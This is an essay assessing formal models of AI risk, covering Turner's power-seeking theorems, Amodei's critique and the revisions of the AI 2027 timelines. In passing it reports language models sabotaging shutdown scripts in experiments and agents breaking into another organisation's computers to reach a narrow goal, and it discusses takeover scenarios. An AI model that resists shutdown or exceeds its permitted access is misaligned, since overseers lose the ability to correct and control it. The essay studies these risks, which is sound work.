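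Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy, though he admitted that the proofs cover simple algorithms that nobody uses for serious work. He also said that optimal behaviour is easier to study than nearly optimal behaviour, and that researchers need to understand it first. He argued that anyone whose safety plan would fail with an optimal agent but work with a realistic one should have a strong explanation of why. He compared his theorems to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, and said it is better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences from real cows matter than to refuse to consider it.

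Ngo answered that a model isn't useful just because it is simple and abstract. He said some such models, like behaviourism, leave the people who study them understanding less than before. His main objection was that an optimal policy is a different kind of thing from a skilled agent. It is more like a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation, and it looks like skill only in very simple cases. In anything like the real world, finding one would take infinite computing power. Ngo said he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

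This problem doesn't show up in the earlier example of Off and the room, which is so small that an optimal agent and a sensible one would make the same choice. In a larger world, their choices can be very different. The theorems define power by what an optimal agent could achieve, so by their definition anyone has the power to win the lottery.

Turner partly accepted this, and gave his own example of bad reasoning. If some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, nearly every optimal agent would carry it out immediately, but this doesn't help us predict what a real agent will do. He thought shutdown was different because people can see that most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, so a more intelligent system should be able to see it too. He also argued that we can rule out some plans without knowing which one the system will choose. He didn't know how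 Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves.

A sensible way to use the theorems, based on Turner's reply, is to remove every option that only an all-knowing agent could find, then check whether the conclusion still holds. For shutdown, it often will. However, Turner assumes that the system chooses means to achieve a goal, and Ngo ended by questioning that assumption. A trained agent acts on the goals it learned, which may not resemble the reward. If neural networks turn out to be very good at learning rules of conduct but very bad at learning to plan, agents could do well on almost any reward without developing instrumental goals.

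Turner was unconvinced at the time. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies, that he himself had been very wrong to disagree, and that ignoring the point had made his work much less valuable. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that have an internal utility function and plan with their own concepts of the world. Whether trained systems are like that is an empirical question.

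His other remarks range from fairly favourable to scathing. When he presented the 2022 paper on retargetable decision-makers, he said it had a chance of applying to realistic training, unlike its predecessor. In a later memo, written after he read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, he called both papers irrelevant counting arguments. He also wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours because he had thought of reward as something a trained system tries to maximise. He argued that in modern methods, reward mainly controls how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the network after each action.

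An author's change of mind is weak evidence about a theorem, and Turner may have been too hard on himself in the memo. But his change of mind shows that a misleading model has a downside that its defenders rarely consider.

### Economists on false assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the things it is supposed to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. On this view, it wouldn't matter that Turner's agents are impossibly competent, as long as trained systems behaved as the theorems imply. But a model that predicts badly would be a bad model, so Friedman's view doesn't support keeping one.

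Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, objected that economists often use models to extrapolate to new situations. A model's good record justifies this only if its conclusions were accurate because its assumptions were close enough to the truth. A formula that ignores air resistance works for a compact ball falling from a roof, but not for a feather. Someone who knew only that the formula had worked for balls could not foresee that it would fail for the feather.

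Formal models of AI risk are nearly always extrapolations, since they concern systems more capable than any that exist. Suppose every shutdown test for ten years agreed with the theorems, but only because the tested systems were imitating stories about rebellious machines. We could not use that agreement to predict how a later system trained without those stories would behave.

Gibbard and Varian add that errors in an assumption may do little harm if they aren't systematic. People don't optimise perfectly, but if their mistakes go in all directions, a model of perfect optimisers may still describe the average. The same defence would work for Turner's theorems only if trained systems fell short of optimal behaviour in random ways. They probably don't, because a language model trained on human writing departs from optimal behaviour in a particular direction, towards what people would do.

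Some models are not even meant as approximations. Gibbard and Varian call them caricatures, because they emphasise selected aspects of a situation to the point of distortion. A famous candidate is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, which Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, examines in detail. Each owner knows the quality of her car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers value any given car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price p, however, only people whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner, and a buyer values it at

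3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4.

Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" models a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody buys one. This is a hopeless description of the real used-car market, but economists regard the paper as a major contribution. Sugden reads the model as an extreme version of a tendency in real markets, which lowers the quality of the cars on sale without stopping trade altogether.

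Sugden thinks such models describe imaginary worlds, and that we reason from them to the real world by induction, much as we reason from one case to a similar one. We can be more confident in the inference if the imaginary world is a credible account of what could have been true. In a passage quoted in *Introduction on Modeling*, he says a model's assumptions must fit with one another and with what we know about real causes.

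By this standard, a world where agents have a perfect answer for every situation isn't very credible. An agent whose behaviour changes when developers change its reward is much more credible, because developers rely on this all the time. We therefore have more reason to draw conclusions about real systems from the 2022 theorem than from the 2021 theorems.

### Showing that something could happen

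Physicists can usually say how to correct a simple model. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, discuss a model of one planet orbiting the Sun. The model is false because it leaves out the pull of the other planets, but physicists can use Newton's laws to add those forces and calculate the orbit more accurately. Reutlinger and colleagues call this an embedded toy model because it belongs to a well-confirmed theory, and they call a toy model without such a theory autonomous.

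Their main example of an autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Agents of two colours start at random places on a grid. An agent moves to an empty spot if fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds, the grid separates into single-colour blocks, although every agent would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood.

Schelling's model provides a how-possibly explanation, which shows that an outcome can arise in a certain way without showing that it did or will. It refutes the claim that segregation must result from strongly racist attitudes. It doesn't show that Chicago became segregated this way, since it leaves out factors such as income and assumes that anyone dissatisfied can move.

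This distinction helps to explain the disagreement between Ngo and Turner. The spherical cow is an embedded model, because we can use mechanics to work out what difference the legs make. Nobody has an equally well-confirmed theory of how a trained agent's behaviour differs from an optimal agent's. Turner could therefore start with a model of optimal agents, but he had no reliable way to correct it for trained ones.

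His work does rather well as a how-possibly explanation. It shows that an agent could avoid shutdown even if its goal doesn't mention survival and nobody has given it a fear of being switched off. Similarly, the growth equation for AI research shows that software progress could accelerate on a fixed number of chips. Neither result shows that the outcome is likely. Language models have now sabotaged shutdown scripts in experiments, so nobody needs a theorem to show that an AI system can resist shutdown. People want to know why these models resisted, and the theorems offer only one possible explanation.

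*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges toy models because they exclude factors known to matter and rest on idealisations that nobody can remove by the usual methods. This is a problem for Turner's theorems because an outcome may be possible for the agent in the model but not for a neural network. If Ngo's speculation about rules of conduct were correct, training might never produce the kind of agent the theorems describe.

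Toy models can also lead to better models. In one model of incomes that Reutlinger and colleagues describe, people meet in pairs, pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version lets them keep some savings, and it matches income data more closely. Turner's first theorems likewise led to the work on retargetable agents and encouraged work on goals that fit the training data. The newer theorems make more plausible assumptions, but unlike the later income model, they have not yet been shown to match data more closely.

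### Four tests of a claim to clarify

Prediction is clearly not the only reason to build a model. Joshua Epstein's *Why Model?* (2008) lists many others, including explaining things, guiding the collection of data and discovering new questions. But "it clarifies" is too vague to assess. A defender should be able to say that the model does at least one of the following:

- It separates ideas that people had run together.
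- It names a quantity that nobody had measured.
- It rules something out.
- It suggests an experiment that its rivals would not.

Both families of models pass the first test. Turner and his co-authors distinguished having power from choosing it, and found a case where an optimal agent usually takes the route with less POWER. The growth equations separated a jump in the pace of research from sustained acceleration, whereas people had used "intelligence explosion" loosely for either. Some of the clarity also came from critics such as Thorstad, who distinguished between power being useful, agents pursuing it, and agents pursuing it catastrophically.

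The second test gives mixed results. Researchers now try to estimate r, the returns to research. The estimates are poor, but people can at least see which data they lack.

POWER fails this test for real systems. To calculate it, a researcher needs a list of states and a probability distribution over goals, and nobody knows the right list or distribution for a language model. In the room example, dividing Off into nine states that the agent can choose among raises Off's POWER from 0.5 to 0.9, above the room's 0.75. Two careful researchers could therefore disagree about which position gives a language model more POWER, and no measurement of the model's behaviour would show who had listed the states correctly.

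Cotra's effective horizon length falls somewhere between r and POWER. She defined it reasonably clearly, but six years later nobody had measured it for a transformative model. It is also easy to confuse with the length of the tasks a system can complete.

On the third test, the models rule out inferences better than they rule out observations. Turner's theorems rule out the inference that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to avoid shutdown. The growth equation rules out the inference that progress must run away once AI improves AI, because progress slows down when r is below 1. This is useful because Good's original argument seems to make that inference. But the growth models rule out very few observations unless someone fixes r, the initial speed-up and the strength of any bottleneck in advance. An assessor who chooses these numbers after seeing the data can fit almost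 any few years of AI progress.

The last test is whether a model leads to an experiment that someone with a rival explanation might not have thought of. Whitfill and Wu's model gives a reason to compare 10 AI researchers with 100 on the same number of chips. Someone who thought only about labour would expect the larger group to do more and might never run the comparison. For instrumental convergence, the most useful control so far has been to schedule the shutdown for after the task, whereas a researcher who believed that AI models were imitating stories would more naturally have changed the story.

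However, Omohundro's informal argument about a chess-playing robot is enough to suggest that control, so the mathematics wasn't needed for it. The theorems do suggest less obvious experiments, such as training one kind of system on many different rewards or enlarging Thorstad's Dreamland.

Researchers could also test Ngo's suspicion that the optimal-policy theorems make people worse at reasoning about real agents. They could teach the theorems to half of a group of students and ask the whole group to predict the results of unpublished shutdown experiments. The students who learned the theorems should predict more accurately if the theorems help, and less accurate predictions from them would support Ngo's suspicion.

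### Amodei's criticism and the replies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei criticised the argument that training AI on many different tasks will teach it to seek power because power helps with all of them. He thought people had mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He wrote that the argument rests on hidden assumptions, including that AI models single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal and choose their actions purely by the consequences.

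Amodei said practice had diverged from this simple theoretical model. AI models pick up many humanlike motivations and personas from the human writing they learn from. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the AI model a new goal. Developers can also teach an AI model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out every step from the goal.

Critics replied that he had misdescribed the argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people talk about a machine with one goal, such as making paperclips, only because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous. The theorems support Yudkowsky here, because they allow a reward function to give every state its own value and so don't require a narrow goal.

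Amodei's point about consequences is stronger, because the theorems do assume that the agent's goal ranks outcomes and that its choices follow from that ranking. Mowshowitz answers that an agent guided by virtues or rules would also see the value of becoming more powerful, and he expects the psychological complexity of today's models to fade as they improve. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *On the Adolescence of Technology* objected to the phrase "hidden assumption", because people had carefully argued for single-mindedness as a conclusion. The objection is fair, but evidence from trained systems is still needed to show that the conclusion applies to them.

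In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that instrumental convergence describes real dynamics in markets, games, biology and computer security. The commenter linked the idea's failure to predict much about current AI systems to those systems' limited power. They argued that a system without instrumentally convergent tendencies would either be too weak to do what people want from it, or someone could build a stronger system that had them.

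A defender of Amodei answered that an agent can recognise an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might see that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software and still keep coding. Training may have shaped it to do the things that produce good code, without making it search for whatever maximises those chances. People seem to work in both ways. Reaching the Moon required reasoning from ends to means, but experts in established fields often just recognise the right move.

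The examples from markets and biology are good evidence that power is useful under competition. Firms that ignore profit tend to go bankrupt, and animals that ignore food die, so the survivors behave as if they had instrumental goals, whatever their motives. Training an AI assistant, by contrast, favours whatever scores well on the training tasks, and an assistant that never acquires spare resources may score just as well. The comparison would be much closer if many AI systems competed for money and computing power and only the winners kept running. The commenter's point that someone could build a stronger system relies on this kind of competition.

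Both sides also seem to underestimate how much the theory already applies to current systems. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents broke into another organisation's computers to achieve a narrow goal, is a modest version of the behaviour that instrumental convergence implies.

Amodei's alternative doesn't need a specific story about how things go wrong. He argues that AI systems develop many strange behaviours, that some of these will be coherent and destructive, and that the combination of intelligence, agency and poor control is dangerous. This may well be closer to the truth than a theory of optimal agents, because it claims less. But it also rules out little, since almost any misbehaviour would fit it. Some of his examples are easier to check, such as the suggestion that science fiction about rebellious AI shapes a model's expectations about its own behaviour.

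### Excuses and borrowed numbers

Sugden says that a follower of Popper would see all the hallmarks of "pseudo-science" in Akerlof's discussion of real markets. Akerlof lists several markets that resemble his model in some way. He then describes guarantees, brand names and other institutions that prevent real markets from resembling it, and treats these as further support. Sugden nevertheless admires the paper and goes on to defend it.

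A defender of instrumental convergence can do the same thing. They can say that an agent that resists shutdown confirms the theory, and that an agent that accepts shutdown must have been trained to, which shows there was a tendency to overcome. Each claim could be true of some system, but someone willing to make both has stopped testing the theory. Calling the theory a caricature doesn't help, because a caricature can exaggerate a feature the subject doesn't have. The defender should say which of the four tests the model passes and what result would have made it fail.

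Passing all four doesn't justify quoting a model's probabilities. A teacher can use the room example to explain why shutdown might conflict with many goals, but she can't quote its 75 percent as a real system's chance of resisting shutdown. That figure depends on assumptions she dropped when she called the example an illustration.

People learned from Cotra's report to estimate each input to a forecast separately, and it remains useful for that. But this usefulness doesn't justify citing its 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, because that figure depends on an assumed rate of algorithmic progress that turned out to be far too low.

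Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat a failed model as evidence of safety. Suppose someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI systems would seek power dangerously, then raised it to 30 percent because of the theorems. If she later decides that the theorems don't apply to trained systems, she should go back to about 10 percent, not to zero. Similarly, Turner says in his memo that he is only undoing the effect of bad arguments, not claiming that alignment will be easy. He still worries that people will deliberately turn AI models into agents and set them to work on large projects, a danger that doesn't depend on the theorems.

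## Revising a model without protecting it from refutation

Researchers seldom abandon a model after one failed prediction, and they are often right not to. They change an assumption and try again, as Cotra did when she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. But if defenders can change something after every failure, no observation will count against the model.

Around 1970 Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good revisions of a theory from bad ones. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. He called a revision progressive if it predicts something new that researchers then find, and degenerating if it only accounts for the last failed prediction.

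Astronomy has an example of each outcome. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, so Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which astronomers sought for decades but never found because it doesn't exist. In both cases, Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and added a planet that astronomers could look for. Responding to the failed searches by claiming that Vulcan was invisible would have been a degenerating repair.

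### Models of events that may happen once

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a research programme, because a programme can do badly for years and then recover. This is a problem for models of AI risk, because a takeoff may happen only once, and on the worst forecasts nobody would be left to revise the model afterwards. A revised model therefore has to make new predictions about the steps before a takeoff.

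Many revisions change only a probability. If a forecaster lowers the chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 from 55 to 30 percent, neither outcome will refute the new figure. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If governments slow AI down because a scenario alarmed them, the absence of a takeoff is weak evidence about whether the scenario's model was right.

### AI 2027 and its model

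AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems that speed up its own research. The company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and builds superintelligence within about a year. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but by publication the authors' medians were later. An assessor should therefore distinguish the scenario's dates from the authors' probabilities. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected autonomous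 coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". Lifland's median in 2025 had been 2030, so his estimate had moved much less than that comparison suggests.

A timelines model accompanying the story forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double. Later doublings also took 4.5 months each in the exponential version, while in the "superexponential" version each took 10 percent less time than the one before.

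The forecasters also had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland said 10 years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic said 1.5 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the speed-up from AI-assisted research that the full model added.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
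|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

In the superexponential version, making the requirement 80 times as demanding adds only eight months, because the doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. In the exponential version, the same change adds about 28 months, so the choice of curve also determines how much the guess about the requirement matters.

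The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time to close the remaining gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder.

A separate takeoff model started where the timelines model stopped, at the arrival of a superhuman coder. It estimated how long people would need to reach each later milestone at the ordinary pace of research, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. A step that needs four years of ordinary work takes about five months if research runs ten times as fast. Nobody has tested this part, because there hasn't been a superhuman coder yet.

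### titotal's critique and the answer to it

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. He objected that the authors had given little reason for the superexponential curve. The simulation represented uncertainty by drawing most inputs from ranges, but it fixed the 10 percent reduction and the starting horizon of 15 minutes. He also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

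When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022, although one of its forecasters thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted much of the criticism, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding errors. The model's poor fit to the past came largely from a bug, and fixing it moved the median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix and other corrections, several prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

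The authors kept the curve and said they should have given it more weight than their original 45 percent. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential curve can reach in a finite time. They added that 1,000-year and 2,000-year tasks require much the same skills, so the later doublings should be easier.

The argument about infinity shows that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length. It doesn't show that this faster growth had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the one before. titotal seems right that the published model needed a better reason for the 10 percent figure.

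The first year's data couldn't settle the dispute, because after nine months the two versions in the table imply horizons only about 9 percent apart, much less than the error in METR's measurements. After two years the horizons differ almost fourfold, so the superexponential version does make a distinct prediction, but testing it takes time.

titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support. The authors replied that the alternative is to rely on intuition alone, and that someone deciding whether to go to law school already makes an implicit guess about when AI will arrive. That is a fair defence of building a model. It doesn't justify much confidence in one whose median moves by more than two years when people correct its mistakes.

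### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with what happened. It estimated a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 100 percent means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50 percent means half as fast.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
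| Coding time horizon | Two different curves | 104% of the pace of one, 66% of the other |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace, with doubt about the largest training run |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Well behind |

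The time horizon has two results because the graph was misdrawn. Actual progress kept pace with a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but fell well behind the curve the authors had publicised. An assessor who had kept only one of the curves could have reported a success or a failure, depending on which one.

The authors averaged the results within each category and then across categories, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. This gave 58 to 66 percent, which they summarised as roughly 65. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, and their median is 84. The reason for the weighting is sensible, and the authors disclosed the other results, but they chose the weights after the events.

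An average can also hide differences between its parts. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that an 80 percent score for company finances combined revenue that was ahead of the scenario with a valuation that had been behind it. METR's trial, published after AI 2027, found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and the authors then decided that the scenario's starting estimate of AI's speed-up of research in early 2025 had been too high. That error was the main reason the speed-up scored only 17 percent, so the score is weak evidence of how fast the speed-up was growing.

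Some of AI 2027's errors don't favor rival forecasts, because other forecasters made similar ones. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81 percent. The same respondents guessed about half the true total revenue of the leading companies, whereas AI 2027 was nearly right about OpenAI's revenue. The accurate revenue forecast is stronger evidence for the scenario than the benchmark error is against it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that two people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide.

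*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also judged the scenario's qualitative predictions and found most of them on pace. Its authors admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published the scenario. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and they estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that they hadn't named the company they thought was ahead. On LessWrong, another reader pointed out that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is aligned. Those claims matter most to the scenario's darker ending.

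A deeper weakness of measuring pace is that it takes for granted that the world is following the scenario's path and measures only how quickly. If AI progress were about to stop for good, the first sign would be a lower pace, and the authors would move their dates back. Their method does include checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they would need to say beforehand which events would count as that.

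### From December 2025 to November 2026

On 31 December 2025 the authors released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running), and then an intelligence explosion. It also uses a new milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. This is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so dates for the two aren't directly comparable. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

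Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Much of the change came from new data. METR had improved its set of tasks, and the latest models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

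Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a change of judgement, since nobody can measure the horizon an automated coder needs until one exists, although METR can measure the horizon of an existing model.

A simplified calculation shows how much each change could matter. Suppose that the current horizon is one hour and every doubling takes equally long.

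| Doubling time | Required horizon | Months to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 |

Here the faster trend takes 19 months off the forecast and the lower requirement takes off 6. These aren't results from the real model, which is more complicated, but its authors could publish the same breakdown.

Lowering the requirement may also mean counting one piece of evidence twice. Opus 4.6's measured horizon had already helped to shorten the doubling time, and the same system then became a reason to lower the requirement. Kokotajlo could reply that the measurement doesn't capture everything about how useful a model is. That would be reasonable, but he would then need to say what an unimpressive model with the same horizon would have looked like, and whether he would have raised the requirement after seeing one.

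In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a larger change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

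The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, the gain doubles every d months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is

d × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. But he considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for u, because of a METR study, while Anthropic's staff had reported about 4. The lower value gives 44 months and the higher one 13, so uncertainty about how much AI helps today moves the date by more than two and a half years.

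All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement deserves some weight, but the methods aren't fully independent, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three. AI Futures Project says the authors did their best not to look at results while choosing inputs. It acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

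The August post also graded AI 2027 again and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent, with 75 as a round figure. However, the authors had removed older predictions from the set, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping an old benchmark is reasonable because it is weak evidence of the pace a year later, but removing predictions can change the average even if nothing in the world has changed. Suppose five predictions score 20, 60, 70, 80 and 95 percent, for an average of 65. Dropping the lowest raises the average to 76. The 65 and the 75 describe different sets of predictions, so the rise is not by itself evidence that AI sped up.

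The authors did record clear misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects under central control, though the scenario had it doing so in mid-2026. Their worst quantitative error was about AI's prominence in public opinion, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right that the survey question was poor, but an assessor should keep the error on the record and add the better measure for next time.

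They also made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This removed an ambiguity, because some of them had been allowing for government action and others had not. But the forecasts no longer apply if development is slowed, so the authors should say in advance how long a pause, at how many companies, would count as a slowdown.

In November, after METR reported a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their timelines again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system good enough that a company could dismiss all its human researchers, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance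 of arriving before 2029.

This change responds to data, but the data are limited. METR guessed that AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed. If so, METR's plausible range of 1.3-fold to threefold for the whole acceleration puts AI's contribution between about 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold. The speed-up of research had also been the worst-scoring part of the February grading, but nine months later a different way of measuring it put the actual speed-up ahead of the scenario's. This speed-up is probably the most important quantity in the scenario and also the one that researchers measure least reliably.

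The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He complained that many people were only making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. A forecaster who can tell which way the next report will change her estimate should change it now. A large jump after a broadly foreseeable report suggests that the earlier forecast left something out.

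The table sorts the changes by kind.

| Date | Change | Kind of change | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model and milestone | Structure and definition | Poor predictions of later time horizons |
| April 2026 | Doubling time cut from 5.5 to about 4 months | Mostly data | Slower doubling in later models |
| April 2026 | Required horizon cut from three years to one | Judgement | Models with a one-year horizon that still can't replace programmers |
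| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added | Structure | Uplift growing much more slowly than the authors assumed |
| August 2026 | Old predictions dropped from the grading | Scoring | A rescoring of the original set that shows no rise in pace |
| August 2026 | Forecasts assume no slowdown | Definition | Nothing, unless the authors define a slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher expected in 2027 | Data from one company | Later measurements that show a much smaller contribution from AI |

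By Lakatos's standard, the programme has a mixed record. Its hard core is the claim that AI will take over AI research and greatly accelerate it. The dates have moved in both directions, which is a better sign than moving them back every year. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI began to accelerate research noticeably in 2026, which the core claim implies but a model without feedback does not. But the authors called the size of the effect "very unexpected", so it counts as a successful prediction for the original scenario, which they had come to regard as too fast, and not for the revised models of December and August.

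### Changing the structure or only the number

The theorems on power-seeking changed in another way. The 2021 version was about optimal agents, so its defenders could answer any contrary experiment on a language model by saying that the model wasn't optimal. The later theorems are about retargetable agents and agents whose goals fit their training data. These assumptions are closer to real systems, so the theory can be tested in more ways, such as by counting how many separately trained agents avoid shutdown in a new situation.

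The revision produced new predictions, so it counts as progress on the theoretical side of Lakatos's test. There is little to report on the empirical side. The CoinRun results already count against the assumption that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely. A defender who now proposes that some are likelier than others should state what fraction of agents will learn each goal before anyone trains them.

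Joe Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk is an example of a revision to a probability. In a report that he made public in April 2021, he divided the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible to build AI with advanced abilities that plans and understands its situation by 2070: 65 percent.
- People have strong incentives to build it: 80 percent.
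- Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to use: 40 percent.
- Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways: 65 percent.
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40 percent.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Multiplying the values for the six steps gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new values for the steps.

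With the other original numbers unchanged, even complete certainty that the technology will be possible by 2070 would raise the product only to about 8 percent. Faster AI progress therefore can't explain the whole change, unless it also made him more pessimistic about a later step. Doubling the probability that alignment is much harder, from 40 to 80 percent, would be enough. So would moderate increases in three steps, such as raising feasibility to 80 percent, difficulty to 50 percent and loss of power to 55 percent, which gives about 11 percent.

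To move someone from 5 to 10 percent, evidence would have to be about twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Without the revised steps, readers can't tell what that evidence was, or whether Carlsmith had just thought more about the arguments. People can improve an estimate by thinking, and he was right to report that his view had changed. But the new number leads to no prediction that the old one didn't, so nobody can check whether the revision was an improvement. It would be a mistake to cite the rise as evidence that AI became more dangerous between 2021 and 2022.

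### A procedure for revising

Five rules make it much harder to rescue a model by accident:

1. Keep the old version, with its date, and go on scoring it. AI 2027 looked too fast in February 2026 and perhaps slightly slow in November. Nobody would have noticed if the authors had replaced the scenario with their latest medians.
2. Change one component at a time and publish the answer after each change, labelling it as data, judgement, structure or definition. The order can affect how much each change seems to matter, so it's worth trying more than one.
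3. Rescore past data with both versions, on the same questions and with the same weights. The authors of AI 2027 admitted that they hadn't run their first model backwards before releasing it, and doing so might have exposed the bug. Someone without a stake in the result should do the scoring.
4. Publish a new prediction that could fail, preferably one on which the old version or a rival disagrees.
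5. Say in advance what would end the model's use.

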